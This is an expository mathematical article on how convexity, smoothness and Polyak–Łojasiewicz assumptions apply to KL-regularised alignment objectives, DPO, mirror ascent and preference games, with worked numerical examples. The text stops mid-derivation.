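# Convexity and smoothness assumptions in analyses of KL-regularised alignment objectives

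## The objective, and what convexity and smoothness mean

KL-regularised alignment is a family of methods for training language models on human preferences. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Training on a large body of text makes it good at predicting what people write, but not necessarily at answering questions helpfully or refusing dangerous requests. Alignment raises the probability of the responses people prefer, while a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the model close to its starting point. Researchers who want to prove that this training converges, or that a certain amount of preference data is enough, usually assume that the objective is convex (concave, if one maximises it) and smooth. Whether an objective satisfies these assumptions can depend on which quantity one treats as the unknown.

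### From preferences to an objective

The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the complete response y to prompt x. Developers usually first fine-tune the model on good example answers, then keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference policy, π_ref.

The next ingredient is a measure of what people like. Grading a single answer is hard. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, remarks that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and may still be quite sure which of two responses is better. So raters compare pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into numbers. It assumes a hidden score r(x,y), the reward, such that

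P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Developers fit a reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the recorded pairs, where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. This is logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes no comparison, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The preference model is a convenience. Zhao doesn't claim that human values are scalar or logistic, and real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement.

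With a reward in hand, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same draws. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The KL weight β sets the price of moving. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives several reasons for paying it: the penalty discourages reward hacking (finding responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them), it preserves variety, and it makes the optimisation problem well-posed. Without it, J would be a plain weighted average of rewards, and the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response scored highest.

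J has an exact maximiser, which one can find with a Lagrange multiplier. Fix a prompt, differentiate J with respect to each probability π(y|x), and add a constant λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum,

r(x,y) − β·(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Everything here except the reward and the log-ratio is the same for all y, so the log-ratio must equal r(x,y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives the Gibbs policy:

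π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Take two responses that the reference policy considers equally likely, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1 the Gibbs policy gives the better one a probability of 0.73. At β = 10 it gives 0.52, hardly a change, and at β = 0.1 it gives 0.99995. A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The formula is a description of the target more than a recipe, because nobody can sum over all possible texts to compute Z(x). In practice developers sample responses and adjust the policy step by step, and this is why the convergence of gradient methods matters at all.

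Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) by solving the Gibbs formula for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable term β·log Z(x) cancels. This leaves a logistic loss written entirely in terms of the policy, which can therefore be trained directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

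### Convex, strongly convex, smooth, PL

Most optimisation papers study minimisation, so in the definitions let f be a function to minimise, such as −J. Everything said about a convex f also applies to a concave J, with the sign reversed. Let f* be the lowest value of f (or the limit it approaches). The gap is f(x) − f*.

A function is **convex** if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. A twice-differentiable function of one variable is convex exactly when its second derivative is never negative. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−x)) is convex because its second derivative lies between 0 and 1/4. The loss has no minimum, since it keeps falling towards zero and getting flatter as x grows.

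A function is **μ-strongly convex**, for some μ > 0, if it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a quadratic of curvature μ. For a twice-differentiable function of one variable, this means the second derivative is at least μ everywhere. The function x² is strongly convex with μ = 2, but the logistic loss is not strongly convex for any μ because its curvature approaches zero as its input grows in magnitude. A strongly convex function has at most one minimiser.

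A function is **L-smooth** if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. This limits how sharply the function can bend, but not whether it bends up or down. For example, sin x is 1-smooth but not convex. Functions that are convex but not smooth matter more here. One is x·log x on the interval from 0 to 1. Its second derivative, 1/x, is never below 1, so the function is strongly convex, but 1/x grows without bound near zero, so the function is not L-smooth for any L. The KL divergence consists of terms of this shape.

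The **Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality** requires, for some μ > 0 and every x,

½·‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ·(f(x) − f*).

In words, the gradient can be small only where the function is nearly optimal. Polyak and Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963, and *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) revived it for machine learning. Every μ-strongly convex function satisfies it with the same μ, but convexity isn't necessary. The 2016 paper gives the example x² + 3·sin²x, a parabola with ripples. Its second derivative ranges from −4 to 8, so it is 8-smooth and not convex, but its only local minimum is the global one. The paper gives μ = 1/32 for this function, which is valid but smaller than it needs to be, since the ratio ½·f′(x)²/(f(x) − f*) has a minimum of about 0.175, at x ≈ 2.2.

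The logistic loss does not satisfy the inequality over the whole real line because, far to the right, its slope shrinks as fast as its gap, so the squared slope shrinks much faster than the gap. It does satisfy the inequality on any bounded interval. This is one reason theorems about preference losses often confine the parameters to a ball. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* when they derive convergence rates for reward fitting and DPO.

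### What each property buys

Gradient descent moves from x to x − (1/L)·∇f(x). If f is L-smooth, a quadratic of curvature L lies above the function and touches it at x, and following that quadratic to its lowest point gives

f(new x) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

So a step of 1/L never worsens the objective, and it improves it wherever the gradient is not zero. The total improvement can't exceed the initial gap, so after K steps at least one of the points visited has a squared gradient norm of at most 2L·(initial gap)/K.

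A theorem that assumes only smoothness and concludes "converges to a stationary point" guarantees only a near-zero gradient, which may occur at a plateau, a saddle or an inferior local peak. For example, suppose we maximise the sigmoid σ(x), which is smooth and increases from 0 to 1. At x = −10 its slope is about 0.00005, so a search that stops when the gradient is small would stop there. Its value at that point is also about 0.00005, although larger x gives values close to 1.

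Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. If the function is also smooth but not strongly convex, the standard guarantee for gradient descent is that the gap between the current value and the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps, which is slow if high accuracy is needed.

The PL inequality does better, and the proof takes one line. Replace ‖∇f(x)‖² in the improvement bound by the smaller quantity 2μ·(f(x) − f*), and the result is

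new gap ≤ (1 − μ/L)·(old gap).

The gap shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, though the curve looks exponential on an ordinary plot. The number of steps needed depends on the ratio L/μ, called the condition number. With L/μ = 100, each step removes at least 1% of the gap, so 688 steps are enough to cut it a thousandfold. With L/μ = 10,000, the same reduction takes about 69,000 steps. For the rippled parabola, the published μ = 1/32 gives a condition number of 256 and a guarantee of 1,765 steps, while the sharper constant lowers the guarantee to a little over 300 steps. Both guarantees apply to the same function, so a pessimistic constant in a theorem may reflect a loose bound rather than slow convergence.

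Unlike PL, strong convexity guarantees a unique solution and allows acceleration. Nesterov's method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, needs a number of steps proportional to √(L/μ) on strongly convex functions. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their own work, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) report a proof that PL alone can't guarantee this rate. They also note that the sum of two PL functions need not be PL, whereas the sum of a strongly convex function and a convex one is strongly convex. Showing that the reward term and the KL term each satisfy PL therefore doesn't establish that J does.

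Francis Bach objected in 2015, when the three presented the work at a workshop, that μ can be positive but so small that the "fast" rate is slower than the 1/k rate over any realistic number of steps. For example, let D be the distance from the start to a minimiser of a convex L-smooth function. The initial gap is then at most L·D²/2, and the standard 1/k bound falls to a thousandth of that figure in 1,000 steps, whatever μ is. If L/μ is a million, the PL guarantee needs about 6.9 million steps for a thousandfold reduction. A proof of linear convergence therefore establishes little about training time unless the paper also states how large μ is.

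Developers of language models estimate the gradient from sampled responses, so each step contains noise. Karimi and colleagues show in the 2016 paper that, with such noise, a constant step size α gives linear convergence only down to a floor of L·C²·α/(4μ), where C bounds the typical size of the sampled gradients. A smaller step size lowers the floor but slows the descent. According to the retrospective, PL and the gradient bound conflict if both are assumed to hold globally, because under PL the gradient must grow as the gap grows, so no C can bound it everywhere. Possible fixes include keeping the iterates in a bounded region and bounding only the variance of the noise.

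### Convex in what?

In the earlier example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the expected reward without the penalty is p, the probability of the better response. This is linear in p, so it is both concave and convex. A neural network, however, outputs unnormalised scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. If z is the difference between the two logits, then p = σ(z), and the expected reward as a function of z is the S-shaped sigmoid from above, including its plateau. Switching from p to z leaves the policy, the reward and the best achievable value unchanged, but it changes the shape of the objective, because a nonlinear change of variable does not generally preserve convexity.

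Whether the alignment objective is convex therefore depends on which variable it is treated as a function of. Six such variables appear in the literature. Four of them describe the policy: its probabilities, its logits, the parameters of a log-linear policy (one proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x,y)), with fixed features ψ and trainable θ), and the weights of a neural network.

The fifth is the reward. With the policy held fixed, J is simply linear in r, so the useful function to study is the maximum of J over policies. Substituting the Gibbs policy into J shows that this maximum equals β·log Z.

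The sixth is a constraint weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) covers the setting where it arises, in which one reward is the main goal and further preferences enter as constraints. Suppose a second score g, such as harmlessness, must average at least b. The usual technique replaces r with r + λ·(g − b), maximises over the policy, and then looks for the weight λ ≥ 0 that minimises this maximum.

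The constants in the table come from differentiating J, or its maximum, twice. They hold for a single prompt and Euclidean distance. R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, G is the same difference for the score g, and p_min is the smallest probability the reference policy gives any response.

| Variable | Function | Shape | Smooth? | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | J | Strongly concave | No | μ = β; curvature β/π(y) has no upper limit |
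| Reward r | Maximum of J over policies | Convex, not strongly | Yes | L = 1/(2β) |
| Constraint weight λ | The same maximum, with r + λ(g − b) as reward | Convex | Yes | L = G²/(4β) |
| Logits | J | Not concave | Yes | L at most R/2 + (5/2)·β·log(1/p_min) |
| Log-linear parameters θ, features of length at most 1 | J | Not concave in general | Yes | L at most R + 5β·log(1/p_min) |
| Network weights | J | Not concave | Only by assumption | No general constant |

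A larger KL weight β makes J more strongly concave in the policy and makes its maximum value a smoother function of the reward and the constraint weight. But it also raises the bound on L when J is treated as a function of the logits.

The entries for logits are finite but may be too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model works with) and texts of 500 tokens, log(1/p_min) is at least 5,400, so a step size of 1/L computed from such a bound would be tiny. For log-linear parameters, if the Gibbs policy belongs to the log-linear family, the Hessian of J at the optimum is −β times the Fisher matrix, which for these policies is the covariance of the features. J is therefore strongly concave near the optimum, provided that the features vary in every direction.

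Only the last row describes actual training, and the theory is least useful there. Karimi and colleagues state in the retrospective that standard neural-network objectives can't satisfy PL globally, because they have stationary points that aren't optimal. Authors typically assume smoothness in the weights rather than prove it.

### Two traps in notation

The KL divergence isn't symmetric. If a policy gives two responses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5, then KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.37 and KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.51. J uses the first direction, which penalises a policy for giving high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference, while the second penalises it for giving low probability to responses that are likely under the reference.

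Most authors call KL(π‖π_ref) the "reverse" KL, but *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) uses that name for KL(π_ref‖π). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows the usual naming. So does *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), although it uses KL(π_ref‖π) as its own penalty because samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate it. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also follows the usual naming but writes the weight as 1/γ, so its γ is 1/β.

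The label matters because the two penalties have different curvature. That last paper finds that its original objective lacks global strong concavity, and that adding a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) makes it strongly concave on a bounded set of parameters. A reader who takes "reverse-KL" in the majority sense would wrongly attribute this result to the standard penalty in J. For log-linear policies, KL(π_ref‖π) is convex in θ because it is a linear term plus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, while KL(π‖π_ref) is not convex in general.

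The phrase "KL property" (or "KL condition") can also mislead, because in optimisation papers it refers to Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz, not Kullback–Leibler. This property generalises the PL inequality by requiring the gradient norm to be at least a constant times the suboptimality gap raised to some power θ. PL is the case θ = 1/2.

Both meanings of "KL" can occur in one alignment paper. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence against fine-tuning that strips out a model's safety training. Its survey of related work uses "KL distance" for the divergence between models, while its convergence theorem assumes the "KL property", meaning the inequality. The theorem gives linear convergence to a stationary point when the inequality's exponent is above 0 and at most 1/2, and slower convergence when it is between 1/2 and 1. The theorem also assumes L-smoothness in the network weights,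 and the objective it analyses contains no KL divergence.

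## As a function of the policy: concave but not smooth

If the prompt is fixed and the policy can be any vector of probabilities, with one entry for each possible response, then the expected reward is linear in the policy and KL(π‖π_ref) is convex. J is the expected reward minus β times the KL term, so it is concave.

Suppose a prompt allows only three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), their rewards are (0, 1, 2), and β = 1. Multiplying each reference probability by e^r gives 0.7, 0.544 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 1.983. Dividing by Z gives the Gibbs policy π* = (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.4 and no penalty, so its J is 0.4. The Gibbs policy has an expected reward of 1.020 and a penalty of 0.335, so its J is 0.684, which is log Z.

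### The gap to the best policy

If one substitutes the reward formula from the derivation of DPO, r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z, into J, the reference policy cancels:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The last term is zero at π = π*, so

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

This equality holds for every policy. In the example, the gap at π_ref is 0.684 − 0.4 = 0.284, and KL(π_ref‖π*) is also 0.284.

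Maximising J therefore means minimising a KL divergence to a target. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from this and treats alignment as learning a target distribution from preferences. In its preference model, a response's score is proportional to the logarithm of its target probability, so the target doesn't depend on the reference policy. Minimising the divergence to that target means maximising the expected reward plus an entropy term. The paper adds the KL penalty towards the reference policy separately, so its full objective is the usual one with an extra entropy term. It criticises the usual objective because the target depends on β. With plenty of data, one would like to let β go to zero, but then π* puts all its probability on the top-scoring response.

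### Strong concavity

Pinsker's inequality says that KL(p‖q) ≥ ½·‖p − q‖₁², where the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Applied to the gap, it gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≥ (β/2)·‖π − π*‖₁².

In the example, the absolute differences between π_ref and π* add up to 0.694, so the bound is 0.241, not far below the true gap of 0.284.

Strong concavity requires a similar inequality between any two policies, not only at the maximum. A linear function equals its tangent, and the function Σπ·log π exceeds its tangent by exactly a KL divergence, so for any π with no zero entries and any π′,

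J(π′) = J(π) + ⟨∇J(π), π′ − π⟩ − β·KL(π′‖π).

Pinsker's inequality bounds the last term, and J is β-strongly concave in the 1-norm. (The same curvature lies behind the faster statistical rates known for KL-regularised learning.)

The choice of norm matters when there are many responses. Suppose half of a policy's probability shifts from 500,000 responses to 500,000 others, with each response's probability changing by the same amount. The 1-norm of the change is 1, but the Euclidean norm is 0.001, so strong concavity in the Euclidean norm would guarantee almost no curvature for this change.

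The inequality also implies that a policy with a small gap is close to π*, since ‖π − π*‖₁ is at most √(2·gap/β). For a gap of 0.01, the distance is at most 0.14 when β = 1 and at most 0.45 when β = 0.1, out of a possible 2. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, searched KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and related methods. At the bottom of that range, the same gap gives a bound of 4.5, which is more than the maximum possible distance. J is still strongly concave there, but the constant is too small for the bound to restrict the policy at this gap.

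### Why ordinary smoothness fails

The second derivative of J with respect to π(y) is −β/π(y), which grows in magnitude without bound as π(y) approaches zero. At the reference policy in the example, the curvatures are 1.4, 5 and 10. A text of 500 tokens, each with probability ½, has a probability of about 3·10⁻¹⁵¹, so the curvature in its direction is about 3·10¹⁵⁰ times β.

This makes plain gradient ascent fail even with three responses. At π_ref the gradient is (−1, 0, 1), so a step of size 1/β = 1 leads to (−0.3, 0.2, 1.1), which is not a probability vector. The nearest probability vector is (0, 0.05, 0.95), where J is −0.12, lower than at the start, and the slope of J in the first coordinate is infinite.

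An ascent method that never decreases the objective stays among policies at least as good as its starting point, so L only has to be finite on that set. Even if this restriction excludes the boundary, L can still be very large. *Relatively-Smooth Convex Optimization by First-Order Methods, and Applications* (Lu, Freund and Nesterov, 2016) gives the example of −ln x + x², for which L is about e²⁰, or half a billion, on the set of points where the function is at most 10.

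By the gap identity, the best policy that never gives response y has a J lower than that of π* by −β·log(1 − π*(y)). If this shortfall exceeds the initial gap for every y, no policy better than the initial one lies on the boundary. In the example, dropping any response lowers the best achievable J by at least 0.32, more than the initial gap of 0.284, so the boundary is excluded. The second probability can still fall to 0.0073, where the curvature is 137. Dropping a text whose optimal probability is 10⁻²⁰ lowers the best achievable J by only about 10⁻²⁰·β, so for almost any starting policy, the set of better policies reaches the boundary and no finite L exists.

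### Measuring steps by KL

Lu and colleagues replace the squared distance in the definition of smoothness. One picks a convex "reference function" h (which has nothing to do with the reference policy) and measures distance by how far h lies above its tangent:

D_h(y, x) = h(y) − h(x) − ⟨∇h(x), y − x⟩.

This is the Bregman distance. A function f is L-smooth relative to h if

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + L·D_h(y, x),

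and μ-strongly convex relative to h if the reverse inequality holds with μ in place of L. Equivalently, L·h − f and f − μ·h are both convex. The definitions involve no norm, and they allow the curvature of f to blow up wherever the curvature of h does.

For policies, the natural choice is the negative entropy, h(π) = Σπ·log π, because its Bregman distance is KL(π′‖π). The function to minimise, −J, is β·h plus a linear term, so both conditions hold with constant β and the condition number is 1. The survey *First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2021) notes that relative smoothness implies the usual descent lemma, with the Bregman distance in place of the squared distance.

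The matching algorithm is mirror ascent. From the current policy π_t it moves to the policy that maximises

⟨∇J(π_t), π⟩ − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_t),

where η is the step size. This has the same form as J itself, a linear reward minus a KL penalty, so its maximiser is another Gibbs formula: π_{t+1} is proportional to π_t·exp(η·∇J(π_t)). Inserting the gradient, r − β·log(π_t/π_ref) − β, gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(η·r).

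(When the variables are logits, this update reappears as the natural policy gradient.) With η = 1/β, the first factor becomes 1 and the right-hand side is π_ref·exp(r/β), so mirror ascent reaches π* in one step from any starting point with no zero entries. In the example, the step size that sent the Euclidean method to (0, 0.05, 0.95) takes mirror ascent straight to (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). With half that step size, the gap falls from 0.284 to 0.085 and then to 0.022.

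The one-step result does not make the problem easier, because the subproblem with η = 1/β is the original problem, including the sum over all texts in Z. A condition number of 1 means that J is exactly as hard to optimise as its own subproblem. Lu and colleagues remark that the scheme is "somewhat meaningless" unless one can solve the subproblem in each step efficiently. The mirror step becomes useful when the reward changes from one step to the next.

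### Preference games

Some preferences can't be represented by any reward. For example, if most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores for the three responses reproduce those majorities. One alternative is a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and each policy's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its answer. A Nash equilibrium policy of this game wins at least half the time against any other policy.

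The payoff is linear in each policy separately, so it has no curvature to move the players toward the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues tried several methods on a game where b beats a and c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. Its equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Iterated DPO, iterated IPO (a relative of DPO with a squared loss) and SPPO (a self-play method built on the mirror step) all cycled away from it. For mirror-step methods, the average of all the policies visited converges, but using that average means storing and running hundreds of copies of a language model, which is impractical. Researchers therefore want last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

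A KL penalty on each player adds the missing curvature. Against a fixed opponent, a player's objective is then J, with the win rate against that opponent as the reward. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium for β > 0. The mirror step still applies with win rates in place of r. However, the win rates shift after every step because the opponent also learns, so a step size of 1/β is no longer safe.

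Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both give linear last-iterate rates for versions of the mirror step. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, take each step twice. The first gives a provisional policy, and the second uses win rates measured against that policy to move again from the same starting point. All three theorems bound the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy and assume one free parameter per response. The rates below also assume exact win rates. The last two columns give the number of steps that guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the bound at the largest step size allowed.

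| Method | Step size η | Reduction per step | Steps, β = 0.1 | Steps, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror step (Yang and colleagues) | at most β | 1/(1 + ηβ) | 695 | about 69,100 |
| Mirror step (Liu and colleagues) | at most β/(β² + ½) | 1 − ηβ/2 | 702 | about 69,100 |
| Extragradient (Zhou and colleagues) | at most 1/(β + 3) | 1 − ηβ | 211 | about 2,080 |

Dividing β by ten multiplies the bound on the number of mirror steps by a hundred, but the bound on extragradient steps only by ten. Although each extragradient step needs two rounds of win rates, the smaller number of steps more than makes up for this at low β.

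*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon et al., 2026) allows penalties other than KL(π‖π_ref). Its theorem gives last-iterate convergence, without a rate, if the win rate is linear in each policy, η is at most the penalty weight, and the penalty is 1-strongly convex relative to the function that defines the mirror step. When that function is negative entropy, KL(π‖π_ref) meets the convexity condition exactly, but the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), does not. For two responses with reference probabilities p and 1 − p, comparing second derivatives gives the opposite direction a strong-convexity constant of 2·√(p(1−p)), which is 0.6 for p = 0.1 and 0.002 for p = 10⁻⁶. A sum of the two divergences meets the condition if KL(π‖π_ref) has full weight, since adding a convex term can't reduce the constant. In the experiments, a combination of the two directions gave the largest improvement on Mistral-7B.

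Step sizes used in practice are far larger than those in the table. Liu and colleagues also trained language models with INPO, a mirror-step method that their rate covers in the idealised setting. It worked best at 1/η = 0.002 with ηβ fixed at 1/3, so η = 500 and β ≈ 0.0007. At that β their theorem allows η up to about 0.0013, so the step was about 375,000 times the limit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct degraded rapidly after six iterations, and stable training required raising 1/η to about 0.1, which is still 150 times the limit at the corresponding β. Qwen2.5-7B stayed stable at 0.002, so the theorem doesn't explain the stability of either model's runs. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Llama model's extensive earlier post-training made it more delicate.

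Noisy win rates also weaken the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the speed of convergence unchanged but adds a floor of 4σ²·log(3N)/β, where N is the number of possible responses and σ² measures the noise. For texts of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the logarithm is about 5,400. If one estimates each win rate from n yes-or-no comparisons, σ² can be as large as 1/(4n). At that value and β = 0.1, keeping the floor below 1 would take about 54,000 comparisons for every response at every step. The bound may well be loose, but as stated it guarantees little for language models.

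The penalty also changes the equilibrium, which no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every policy. Zhou and colleagues get within ε of the original equilibrium by setting β to ε/(4·log N) and using the uniform distribution over all texts as the reference. With ε = 0.01 and the same texts, β is about 5·10⁻⁷, and a thousandfold reduction takes about 45 million steps.

COMAL keeps β fixed and moves the reference. It solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, even if each round is solved only approximately, provided the errors shrink fast enough. The theorem gives no convergence rate for this outer loop. It also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every text the initial model can produce. Liu and colleagues call this assumption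 mild, and it is weaker than the bounded log-ratios that earlier papers assume. But it fails for a softmax model if any response does worse than some alternative against every opponent, because such a response has zero probability in any equilibrium, while the model gives every string some probability, even gibberish.

### Iterated DPO as a proximal-point method

Moving the reference is also common outside games. In iterated DPO, for example, each round uses the latest policy as the new reference. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, He, Yuan and Gu (2024) interpret this as a Bregman proximal-point method, which repeatedly maximises an objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point.

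Each round solves a β-strongly concave problem, but the sequence as a whole maximises the plain expected reward. After T exact rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(T·r/β), the same policy that a single round with a KL weight of β/T would produce. The penalty therefore slows the drift from the original reference but does not stop it. In the three-response example, the probability of the best response is 0.373 after one round, 0.715 after two and 0.895 after three.

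He and colleagues add momentum. After each round they extrapolate, multiplying the new policy by the α-th power of its ratio to the previous one and renormalising. With α = ½, the third round gives the best response a probability of 0.971 instead of 0.895. For Bradley–Terry preferences, their theorem bounds the shortfall in expected reward by an optimisation error of order (1−α)β/T, up to logarithms, plus a statistical error that grows as (1−α)β shrinks. If the best response also beats the rest by a fixed margin, convergence becomes exponential in T.

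This acceleration is weaker than Nesterov's because the rate is still 1/T, only with a smaller constant. Apart from a coverage coefficient that depends on the policies visited, α and β enter the bound only through the product (1−α)β, so the theorem doesn't separate the effect of momentum from that of a lower KL weight. Whether momentum can do better in a KL geometry is an older question. *Accelerated Bregman Proximal Gradient Methods for Relatively Smooth Convex Optimization* (2018) reports 1/k² convergence in many applications but doesn't guarantee it in advance. *Entropy-Smooth Convex Optimization Cannot Be Accelerated* (2026) gives a negative answer in its title.

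He and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the exact update of every policy in it, and that β times the log-ratio of any two policies in the class is at most R in absolute value. Taken literally, these assumptions conflict unless all responses to a prompt have equal rewards, because repeated updates lower the log-probability of an inferior response without limit. Applying the first assumption only to the policies reached in T rounds removes the conflict, but R then has to grow with T.

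On Mistral-7B, two rounds with momentum gave a win rate of 37.53% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 37.65% for three rounds of ordinary iterated DPO. Momentum thus saved a round, though a lower β might have done the same.

### The curvature of a χ² penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and adds a χ² penalty. Written as ½·Σ(π − π_ref)²/π_ref and weighted by β, this penalty is quadratic, with curvature β/π_ref(y) everywhere. The KL penalty has the same curvature at the reference policy. But if a response goes from a reference probability of 0.001 to 0.5, the KL curvature falls from 1,000β to 2β, while the χ² curvature stays at 1,000β. At 0.5, the derivative of the penalty with respect to that response's probability is about 7β under KL and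 499β under χ².

In the three-response example, the χ² penalty alone gives (0.42, 0.32, 0.26), with less weight on the rare top-scoring response than the 0.373 it gets under KL. With this penalty, J is smooth in the ordinary sense, and L equals β divided by the smallest reference probability, which is 10 here but extremely large for texts. The χ² penalty also lacks the infinite slope at zero, so at low β the optimal policy can assign some responses zero probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues combine the χ² penalty with KL, which restores both the infinite slope and the unbounded curvature.

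### Where the free-vector picture breaks down

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁴⁹ texts of 500 tokens, too many to store a probability for each, so a language model computes the probabilities from a much smaller set of weights. Zhou and colleagues point out that methods which treat the probabilities as parameters must project back onto valid probability vectors, and that this projection is intractable for a neural network. Many other methods approximate each exact step by a few gradient steps on an inner loss, and the errors accumulate.

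Yang and colleagues have a theorem for parametrised policies. It assumes that the network can represent every exact update, that the inner loss satisfies the PL inequality, and that the reference policy covers the policies visited. The rate is still linear, as it is when the policy is treated as a free vector, but the bound gains error terms. One constant in these terms contains a factor of at least e^(2/β), which is about half a billion at β = 0.1, and the number of samples must grow in proportion to it.

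Concavity of J also helps only if the set of available policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is available too. Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that guarantees for DPO with an added supervised loss rely on this kind of convexity condition, which large language models don't satisfy in practice, and that the guarantees can fail without it.

Finally, a language model outputs next-token probabilities, and the probability of a text is their product. Suppose a model writes a first token A with probability a, and after A a second token B with probability b. The text AB has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0, so the expected reward is a·b. Let the reference policy set both probabilities to ½. The penalty is the KL divergence for the first token plus a times the one for the second. If a and b both increase by t from the reference, the second derivative of J with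 respect to t is 2 − 6β at t = 0. J therefore curves upward there for every β below 1/3, so it is not concave in the next-token probabilities.

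## As a function of the reward or of a constraint weight: convex and smooth

For a single prompt, the maximum of J over policies, β·log Z, is the following function of the reward:

V(r) = β·log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E_ref averages over responses drawn from the reference policy. Developers don't know the true reward and have to estimate it from limited data. The shape of V determines how much the resulting policy loses when the estimate is wrong.

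V behaves like a softened maximum. It approaches the reference policy's average reward when β is large and the highest reward when β is small. For the earlier example of three responses with reference probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2), the average reward is 0.4, and V is 0.684 at β = 1 and 1.77 at β = 0.1.

### The derivatives of V

The derivative of V with respect to the reward of a single response y is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is π*(y), so the gradient of V is the Gibbs policy. In the example at β = 1, the third response has a Gibbs probability of 0.373, so raising its reward by 0.01 raises V by about 0.0037.

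For the second derivative, let v(y) be a change in the reward of each response. The curvature of V in the direction v is

Var(v)/β,

with the variance taken under the Gibbs policy. A variance is never negative, so V is convex. If no reward changes by more than 1, the variance is at most 1, so V is smooth with constant 1/β when one measures distance by the largest change in any single reward. (For Euclidean distance the constant is 1/(2β).) Neither constant grows with the number of possible responses, so both remain usable for texts.

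V is not strongly convex. Adding the same constant to every reward raises V by exactly that constant, so V has no curvature in that direction. V also has almost no curvature in the reward of a response that the Gibbs policy almost never gives.

The smoothness of V is equivalent to the strong concavity of J in the policy. The gradient of V is the policy that maximises J, and if J curves strongly, this policy can't move far when the reward changes a little. A strong-concavity constant of β for J therefore gives a smoothness constant of 1/β for V.

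### The cost of a wrong reward

Suppose developers have an estimate r̂ with error Δ = r̂ − r, and compute the exact Gibbs policy π̂ for it. The true value of that policy is V(r̂) minus the average of Δ under π̂. Since π̂ is the gradient of V at r̂, the loss is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = V(r) − V(r̂) − ⟨∇V(r̂), r − r̂⟩.

This is the height of V at the true reward above its tangent at the estimate, and it is the gap β·KL(π̂‖π*) in another form. A smooth function rises above its tangent at most quadratically, so

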